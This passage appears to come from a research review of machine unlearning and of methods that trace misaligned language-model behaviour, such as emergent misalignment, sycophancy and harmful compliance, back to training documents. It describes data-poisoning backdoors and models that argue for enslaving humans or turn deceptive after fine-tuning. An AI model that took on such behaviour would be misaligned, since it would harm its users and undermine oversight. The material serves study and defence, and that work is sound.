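| Before unlearning | −7.03 | 0.62 | −8.54 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.56 | 0.51 | −0.86 | 0.57 |
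| Weighted gradient ascent | −0.24 | 0.64 | −1.30 | 0.58 |
| NPO | −1.49 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| RMU | −1.53 | 0.52 | −1.43 | 0.59 |
| Weighted gradient ascent on selected tokens | −0.16 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.61 |

Weighted gradient ascent makes smaller updates on text the model has already forgotten. RMU changes the model's internal activations on the forget set instead of its output probabilities. The last row shows one of Wu and Zhou's own methods, which applies updates only for the fifth of tokens that seem to carry the facts. It finds them mainly by hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much each answer token's probability changes.

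Every method brought the model much closer to the reference on this test, but all of them made Qwen noticeably worse at other questions. The test compares only the ratios for questions in the forget set, and a high p-value shows only that it found no difference. The smallest forget set has 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference there.

Scores that don't use the reference can be misleading. Prenkaj and colleagues measured forgetting by how little the model's answers overlapped with its original ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO and SimNPO scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting 20 authors, but model utility fell to zero. A model that can't answer anything will score well on this measure. Prenkaj and colleagues ran these methods with default settings, so careful tuning might have prevented the loss of utility, as Wu and Zhou's results for NPO suggest.

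The choice of scores can also change which method looks best. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU that included gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. Gradient difference strongly suppressed the forget set but scored badly on privacy because the model differed too much from the reference. Making a text far less probable than it is under the reference can reveal that someone tried to remove it. Leaving out the privacy score reversed the ranking in favor of gradient difference.

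### Suppression is not removal

Yoon, Jun and No argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only suppresses outputs. Many evaluations count it as success when the model fails to give a particular answer, without comparing the model to a retrained reference. A model trained to refuse every question about the forget set would do very well on such tests, whereas the reference might give partly correct answers. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the reference, and use other names for training a model to refuse, editing its facts, scrambling its internal representations or filtering its outputs.

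They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned from another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If the developer trains the model to refuse the problems in that dataset, it will appear to have forgotten the solutions. But they may have made it better at mathematics in general. If the reference lacks that improvement, a model that keeps it is still influenced by the data.

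The same problem could affect a misaligned behavior. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a model deceptive in other conversations. Teaching it to refuse medical questions would remove the direct evidence of the training data but leave the deception in place. An evaluation should therefore test the broader behavior and compare the result with the reference.

Even a comparison with the reference can fail to detect suppression. Prenkaj and colleagues' own method leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds small networks, called gates, that read the model's internal activity and turn down selected neurons when a prompt concerns the forget set. The gated model passes TOFU's statistical test, with a p-value above 0.05. Yet deleting the gates restores the original model exactly, so the weights still contain everything the model learned from the forget set.

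Prenkaj and colleagues nevertheless describe the knowledge as gone. Their best evidence comes from a benchmark about real people, which uses adversarial prompts to try to draw out the facts the model was meant to forget. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the next-best method. This is good evidence that a user who can only send prompts would struggle to recover the facts, but it doesn't show that they are gone from the model.

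Suppressing knowledge without removing it may sometimes be enough for safety. If a deployed assistant never gives a harmful reply, its users may not care whether the knowledge remains. Yoon, Jun and No agree that suppression is often sufficient when the only goal is to control outputs. The argument is strongest when one company runs the model and nobody else can change it. But companies also update their own models, sell fine-tuning to customers and publish weights. In these cases, suppression is enough only if it survives further training.

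### How forgotten answers return

It often doesn't, even if the further training is brief and harmless. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors, using gradient ascent, NPO and a third method called SCRUB. They concentrated on questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the author's full name. With enough unlearning steps, the model stopped giving the names. The team then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets:

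- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, with the authors' names in the text
- questions that ask for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the forgotten questions

Fine-tuning on the second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the first, for all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first dataset recovered none of the names, even with many steps of fine-tuning, while the second recovered some within a few steps. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but fine-tuning on the second dataset could restore them completely. The second dataset doesn't contain the forgotten names, and a model is very unlikely to produce the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti by chance for an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, so the information must have remained in the weights.

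Yoon, Hong and colleagues traced the problem to the words that unlearning had affected. Most answers began with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss more on these common words than on the names. The model had mainly unlearned how to start the sentence. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the name.

In a related experiment on Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much of the forgotten knowledge as training on descriptions of Harry Potter. Screening fine-tuning data for the forgotten topic would not catch such text.

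The team then paraphrased the forget questions in many ways and unlearned the paraphrases. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on the second dataset no longer brought back any names. The average score on the remaining authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, because the model needed fewer steps to forget and so lost less of its other knowledge. These results show resistance to one kind of further training, but other kinds might still recover the names.

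Although the experiment involved invented names rather than misaligned behavior, it weakens the case for relying on suppression, because a developer might accidentally bring back a suppressed behavior. An auditor should fine-tune the unlearned model on harmless data and repeat the tests, ideally doing the same with a retrained reference model.

### Similar documents left in the data

A developer can also remove a document correctly and still find its content in the model, because similar documents remain. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training image classifiers on small datasets in which some images had several altered versions. They then retrained without one target image and tried to reconstruct it from the new model's parameters. The reconstruction still closely resembled the target when its altered versions stayed in the data, but no longer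 resembled it when the dataset contained no altered versions.

The team ran a similar test on language models with about 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Each target was a question with its answer, and the team compared models fine-tuned with and without 50 paraphrases of it. They used eight variants of common unlearning methods because retraining would have taken too much compute. After a model unlearned only the target, its answer to the target question usually stayed closer to the original answer if the fine-tuning data had included the paraphrases.

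The standard definition of unlearning compares a model with one retrained without the target document, so retraining always meets it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even retraining can fail to meet the definition of unlearning, because the target's influence survives through similar examples. But the influence that remains belongs to those examples. If the data contain two 8s and we remove one, the other still raises the mean through its own influence. Yoon, Jun and No take this view and say that a correctly unlearned model should still give an answer that the remaining data support.

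This is a disagreement about what a removal request means. Matching the reference model seems right when someone asks a company to delete one record. It may achieve nothing for an auditor who wants to stop a harmful behavior, because the reference model has the behavior too. The auditor needs a forget set that includes the similar documents. For images, Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest searching the data for the examples most similar to the target and removing those as well.

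### Choosing the forget set

Finding all the relevant documents in a real corpus is much harder, as Jha and colleagues found when they studied requests to stop a model from reproducing songs and books. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least one in 1,000 to the next 100. For each model, they chose 50 works to suppress and built several forget sets. Some came from searches of the training corpus. Another contained the exact test passages, which gave the method an unrealistic advantage.

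The table shows averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to forget.

| Forget set | Unlearning method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search of pretraining data | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
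| Keyword search of pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| Exact test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |

No combination both suppressed the requested works and left the others mostly intact. The damage to other abilities depended on the method. With the exact passages, SimNPO lowered the average score on six general tests by 5.1 percentage points, while UNDIAL left it almost unchanged.

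Jha and colleagues suspect that different works draw on the same training text, so suppressing one affects the others. Songs share idioms, stock phrases and quotations. For example, "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of the song appears in a corpus older than the song, measured by matching runs of seven words. A forget set that includes the poem could affect every other text that quotes it, while one that leaves it out may not stop the model from completing the lyrics.

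### Removing poison

Poisoned data provide a stricter test because the harmful behavior appears on new prompts, so the developer can't remove it by blocking a few known answers. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024), cited by Yoon, Jun and No, reports experiments in which existing unlearning methods received forget sets containing only poisoned examples, so incomplete attribution can't explain the failures. The methods often failed to remove the behavior across several kinds of attack and model.

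In practice, a developer will probably find only some of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues named this problem corrective unlearning in 2024. Deleting the known examples and retraining doesn't solve it, because the new model learns the same behavior from the undiscovered ones. In their experiments, SCRUB and another standard method had limited success, and only after the developer had identified at least 80% of the poisoned examples.

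A model retrained without the known poison is the wrong target here because it still contains the backdoor. A method that matches it perfectly preserves the backdoor too. To repair the model, the method has to generalize from the known poison to the rest.

Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the training data as a whole. Let aᵢ be the importance of parameter i for the known poison and bᵢ its average importance over all the data. If aᵢ is more than α times bᵢ, the method multiplies the parameter by λbᵢ/aᵢ, capped at 1. With α at 10 and λ at 1, a parameter that is 50 times as important for the poison shrinks to 2% of its value. Because the method does no further training, undiscovered poison can't reintroduce the behavior.

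In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved this method by making the importance estimates less extreme and by choosing how strongly to weaken parameters based on how the model's accuracy changed on the known poison. They tested it on image classifiers in which a small pattern of white pixels triggered a wrong label. Poison made up between 0.2% and 2% of the training images, and the number of poisoned images the developer knew about ranged from one to all of them.

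| Method | Poison effect repaired | Loss of accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | not reported |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Schoepf and colleagues' version | 93.72% | 1.41% |

These averages combine cases with very different shares of known poison. The results show that a developer can sometimes remove a behavior without finding every document that caused it, and can do better than retraining. But all the poisoned images shared one simple pattern, so a few examples could reveal the parameters that responded to it. The experiments didn't include language models, and a misaligned behavior that a language model learned from many different documents may have no such pattern.

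### Filtering before training

Developers can also remove unwanted documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models showed little of the dangerous knowledge and no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to the removed material, more than ten times the resistance achieved by methods applied after training.

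We would expect this contrast with relearning if unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. The filtered models had to learn the material from scratch, whereas Yoon, Hong and colleagues' unlearned models recovered names that weren't in the new training data. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Their filter also targeted a subject that a classifier can recognize from the text, and a classifier can't do that with the number sequences that pass hidden traits between models.

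Filtering also doesn't need to be as precise as unlearning. Removing thousands of harmless biology documents loses only a little training data, whereas adding harmless documents to a forget set trains the model to be worse at what they teach. To filter, a developer needs to know only what kind of document to exclude, not which documents would have caused a behavior. However, the developer must choose that kind before training or else retrain the model.

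An auditor who discovers a misaligned behavior in a finished model therefore needs a nearly complete list of the training documents that caused it. Attribution methods don't yet produce one. Influence rankings omit some influential documents, and text searches miss documents that express the same content in different words. Jha and colleagues call using influence methods to choose forget sets from trillions of tokens an open challenge. For now, a developer can suppress the behavior and keep testing for its return, or filter out a broad class of documents and retrain.

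## Tracing misaligned behavior to training data

Someone has to find the data behind a misaligned behavior before a developer can filter it out or make the model unlearn it. Much of the research on this problem uses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming (recounted in Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has a similar effect.

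Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same datasets doesn't cause the misaligned behavior, so further training alone can't explain it. A common explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, and the character then appears in other conversations. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning examples bring out the behavior but pretraining documents made it possible, so an auditor would want to trace the behavior to both.

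### Which bad examples matter most

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether every bad example contributes equally to misaligned behavior. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, one each on cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples each time. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten replies to each question. Another model scored the replies from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9, and the team counted scores below 3 as misaligned.

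A count of misaligned replies has no gradient, but the average score does, because the probability of each reply changes smoothly with the parameters. Let p(y) be the probability of reply y, s(y) its score and S the average score. Then

∇S = Σ p(y) (s(y) − S) ∇log p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Paulo and colleagues estimated this gradient from the ten replies they had. If the ten scores average 6, a reply with a score of 1 gets a weight of −5 and a reply with a score of 8 gets a weight of 2. Anything the replies have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The team combined this gradient with EK-FAC, the usual approximation of the curvature, to score every training example.

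To test the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times, using four random starting points and three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. The table shows the results for career advice.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
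| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples probably raised the rate because they had been diluting the effect of the others. Having fewer training steps doesn't explain the increase, since repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number gave almost the same results.

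The team also trained models on one tenth of the data at a time. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below. The rates for the tenths in between mostly followed the ranking, though not at every step.

None of this identifies a single responsible example. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The dataset therefore contains about 20 separate subsets that could each produce the whole behavior, so removing one example should make almost no difference. Removing even the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate by only 5 points, an average of about 0.004 points per example. Twelve retrainings yield 5,280 replies, which gives the rate a standard error of at least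 0.7 points, so this experiment could not detect the effect of removing one example.

One pass through the smallest sets in the study, which had 59 examples (1% of the data), caused little misalignment. When the team repeated the examples to match the number of steps in ordinary training, the 59 most influential produced most of the full effect and the 59 least influential produced almost none. A small set can therefore be enough to cause misalignment without being necessary for it.

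Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some examples more influential. They had a language model rate each one for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference may be in how well the model learned to give bad career advice. It gave such advice slightly less than 80% of the time after training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

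### Whether the ranking carries over to other models

The most influential examples differed between models. Influence scores had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 when the same model was fine-tuned with different random seeds. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the misalignment rate usually changed in the intended direction, but by less than with OLMo's own scores.

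The agreement between seeds is much higher than Lee and colleagues found between pretraining runs when they used MAGIC, which follows every training step. The stable ranking is more convenient for an auditor, but it doesn't prove that the score for any particular example is correct.

A developer who wants to clean a dataset for several models could therefore use one model's scores as a rough filter. To explain why a particular model misbehaves, an auditor should compute the scores from that model.

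### When reading the documents works better

WildGuard's task was difficult in the main experiment because every example was harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering by influence still changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

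Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), got a different result with a similar mixture. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove. Two of these, the probe and the activation method, compare the model's internal activity on a document with a direction that represents the behavior.

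| Method of choosing examples | Bad examples left | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 163 | 0.0% |

Filtering by influence scores did little better here than removing examples at random. It removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, which is further evidence that some bad examples have larger effects than others. Training noise may account for some of the difference.

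If harmful training examples look harmful, an auditor should have a language model read them before trying more complicated methods. Influence scores are more useful when every document in a suspicious batch looks equally bad, or when the text shows no sign of the problem.

### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

Influence functions are usually applied to one particular answer, and the training documents they identify can reflect its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions linked this reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, which would not help an auditor find the source of the violence.

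Concept Influence replaces the loss on the answer with a measure of a trait inside the model. At a chosen layer, the model's activity on an input x is a list of numbers, a(x). Researchers can find a direction v in this space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", for example by comparing the activity when the model displays the trait with the activity when it doesn't. The strength of the trait is then

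f(x) = v·a(x),

and the influence of a training document z on it is

I(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the ordinary influence function with f as the behavior measure, although Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.

They also show how this formula relates to cheaper methods that don't require gradients:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The score is now the overlap between the trait's gradient and the document's gradient, with the sign reversed.
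2. Use the chain rule to write both gradients in terms of the layer's activity. The score becomes −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to that activity, and M describes how changing the parameters to fit the document would affect the activity on x. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀg.
3. Training moves the activity in the direction of −g. Approximate this direction by the activity on the document's response minus the activity on the response the model would have written itself. The overlap of v with this difference is called the projection difference.
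4. Leave out the model's own response. The score is now just v·a(z), called the vector filter.

The last step can greatly change an example's score. Suppose the trait has a strength of 3 in a training response and 2.9 in the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter scores the example 3, but the projection difference scores it only 0.1, because the model already responds in nearly the same way and has little to learn from it.

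The derivation doesn't guarantee that the replaced matrices are close to the identity, so support for the low-compute methods has to come from experiments. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, medical errors, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained on different parts of the ranking and had a language model score how "evil" the replies were.

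On all four datasets, Concept Influence changed the trait more predictably than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples produced one about ten times as high.

The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. But it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 for Concept Influence, not counting the time Concept Influence needs to approximate the Hessian.

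The vector filter also worked best in a more realistic test on conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. A developer could use the filter before fine-tuning, since it requires only the original model.

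An auditor can rank training documents for a trait that appears in many different replies, using little enough compute to cover a large dataset. However, someone has to define the trait first, and the low-compute scores measure how strongly a document expresses the trait, not how the model would behave if trained without that document.

### Tracing a behavior in preference data

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which data was bad. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. It appeared in OLMo 2 7B during preference training, a stage of fine-tuning that takes two responses to each prompt and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they came with a formatting instruction,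 such as a word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 such requests. For each one, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the old refusal from its activity on the new, harmful response, then averaged these differences to get a probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activity on the rejected response from the activity on the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the probe.

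In the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, more than filtering with a gradient method or a language model did. Those two methods worked better when removing the smallest number of pairs tested. Once the probe existed, scoring the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

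Two other changes reduced the behavior more than removing pairs did. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84%. Goodfire's method found a flaw that the developers of OLMo 2 could act on, but the flaw was in thousands of labels and a few sources rather than in a single document.

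### When the cause is spread through the whole dataset

The same method failed on another behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. The roughly 260,000 training pairs included only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none of these showed the model giving in to a false objection. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect.

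Differences between the models that wrote the responses explained the behavior much better. In half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the accepted and rejected responses lowered that rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

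As with subliminal learning, the trait came from the source of the data and was not visible in individual examples. An auditor could have found the cause by testing the models that generated the data, but not by ranking the pairs.

Even the training stage responsible for a behavior can be in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested several open models at successive stages and found that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training, which often had little or no further effect. The two studies used different tests and models, so they don't necessarily conflict. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly during preference training in another model, Tülu 3. An auditor should compare saved versions of the model under investigation before deciding which stage's data to search.

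### Removing examples and rewriting them

Filtering also fails for many ordinary habits that models pick up in fine-tuning. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest. This generally worked no better than removing random examples for every habit except refusing harmful requests.

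Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Removing all bold markers from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either. A model fine-tuned only on programming problems still developed most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already created an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any conversational fine-tuning data would bring it out. They had less success explaining why the phrase about feelings persisted, since the model seemed to learn it during fine-tuning.

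*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether high-scoring examples are useless in such cases or whether removing them is the wrong intervention. The experiments focused on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the researchers used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses to either decline or answer. They did the same with random examples and kept the data order fixed.

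Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the abstention rate in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The table shows results from a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests, using the examples that most influenced refusal. The scores come from two safety tests, and higher scores mean safer behavior.

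| Change to the examples | Selection | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | influence | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | influence | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Weight doubled | random | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | influence | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten to refuse | random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | influence | 0.334 | 0.416 |
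| Rewritten to comply | random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly promote refusal reduced the model's safety slightly less than deleting random ones, when it should have reduced it more. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but much of this came from the rewriting itself rather than from the choice of examples. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply was almost as harmful as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also lowered the model's score on a test of answering harmless questions from 0.516 to 0.252.

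Redundancy probably explains why rewriting works when deletion doesn't. After a deletion, the model still learns the behavior from the remaining examples, but rewritten examples train it against that behavior. A developer can therefore use influence scores to choose where corrected responses will have the most effect. But the success of rewriting is not evidence that the original responses caused the behavior. For example, the selected prompts included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which is well suited to teaching a model to decline whether or not the original response had any effect.

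Paulo and colleagues may have had more success with deletion because all their examples taught the same kind of bad behavior and they removed a fifth of them at once. In a large and varied dataset, removing 2.5% of the examples can easily leave enough others to produce the same behavior.

### Villains in the pretraining data

Vetter and colleagues looked for the pretraining documents behind the malicious characters that fine-tuning seems to strengthen. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They induced emergent misalignment in four open models by fine-tuning them on bad advice, then looked for features that were more active than in models fine-tuned on good advice. To test whether a feature caused misalignment, they increased its activity in a well-behaved model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally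 activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Increasing it made 62% of the model's replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The team then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, stories about domination and accounts of abuse. Some features responded to a style instead of a subject, such as sarcasm in blog posts on many topics.

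To test whether this text could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 documents for each of three features and turned them into conversations. A language model wrote a matching prompt for each document and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. The highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on these conversations was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's replies were incoherent. The team then had a language model write a new prompt and response using each document only as inspiration. Fine-tuning on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B and 10.8% in the smaller Gemma 2 9B, with less than 10% of replies incoherent.

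The content still mattered. When the team repeated the process with random web documents as inspiration, the rate for Gemma 3 was 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for the villain documents at the same learning rate. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model-written examples worked because of their question-and-answer form or because of some other feature of language-model text.

The human-written text may still have created the features, even though it failed in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a finished model on a story tests whether the story can bring out an existing character, not whether thousands of such stories created that character during pretraining. The ranking doesn't establish that they did either, because it only shows which documents activate a feature. The team also had to search a public collection, because the models' developers haven't published their pretraining data. An auditor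 could use the method to identify the kind of text that may be responsible, but testing that would require changing the pretraining data.

### Changing what the pretraining data says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran such a test for text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary web text and another used the same text without most discussion of AI, which a filter found in about 9% of the pretraining data. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly or well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

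The team then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The situations were in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in only one set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
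|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Grosse and colleagues found that articles on the dangers of AI had high influence scores for an assistant's talk of gaining power. The drop from 45% to 31% is evidence from retraining that text about AI, taken as a whole, affects such behavior. It can't show which articles mattered, or even whether articles about danger mattered more than other text about AI. Adding about 7.5 million documents on well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 points, an average of about five millionths of a point per document.

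Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind and couldn't measure training noise. The large effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be, especially since the other questions showed no change. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting badly in a real task.

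After the team fine-tuned all the models in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI had been more misaligned than the ordinary-text model before fine-tuning, but was less misaligned afterwards. An auditor who measured the influence of those documents before fine-tuning would have got its direction wrong for the finished model. The documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned them on bad examples.

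A developer can still use these results without knowing which documents matter. Adding the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The developer could therefore try different mixtures without repeating all of pretraining.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the training documents are responses the model has just written, each with a reward. Removing one response changes the model slightly, so it writes different responses for the rest of the run. The leave-one-out effect of an early response therefore includes its effect on later training data.

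Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods can find the responses that taught a behavior under these conditions. The experiment, BehaviorTrace, used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. After brief fine-tuning on ten examples, the model had begun to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to about half of the responses that contained "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to find these rewarded responses.

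As a group, such responses do cause the behavior. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus was available throughout training, retraining without the rewarded responses lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Retraining without the same number of other responses did not change that rate.

At first sight, the attribution methods also seemed to work. About 40% of the responses they ranked highest were among the rewarded ones, compared with 9% for random choice. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behavior, did about as well. This follows from how GRPO works. With four responses to each prompt, the weight of a response in training is

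(reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four rewards.

If all four responses have the same reward, their weights are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one gets a bonus of 8 and the others get 0, the weights are about 1.7 and −0.6. The bonus therefore created large gradients in the steps where it applied, and the methods were mostly detecting that training had happened. Among the steps with nonzero gradients in the bonus period, the methods did no better than chance. They couldn't have done much better, since Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient for all the responses in a step.

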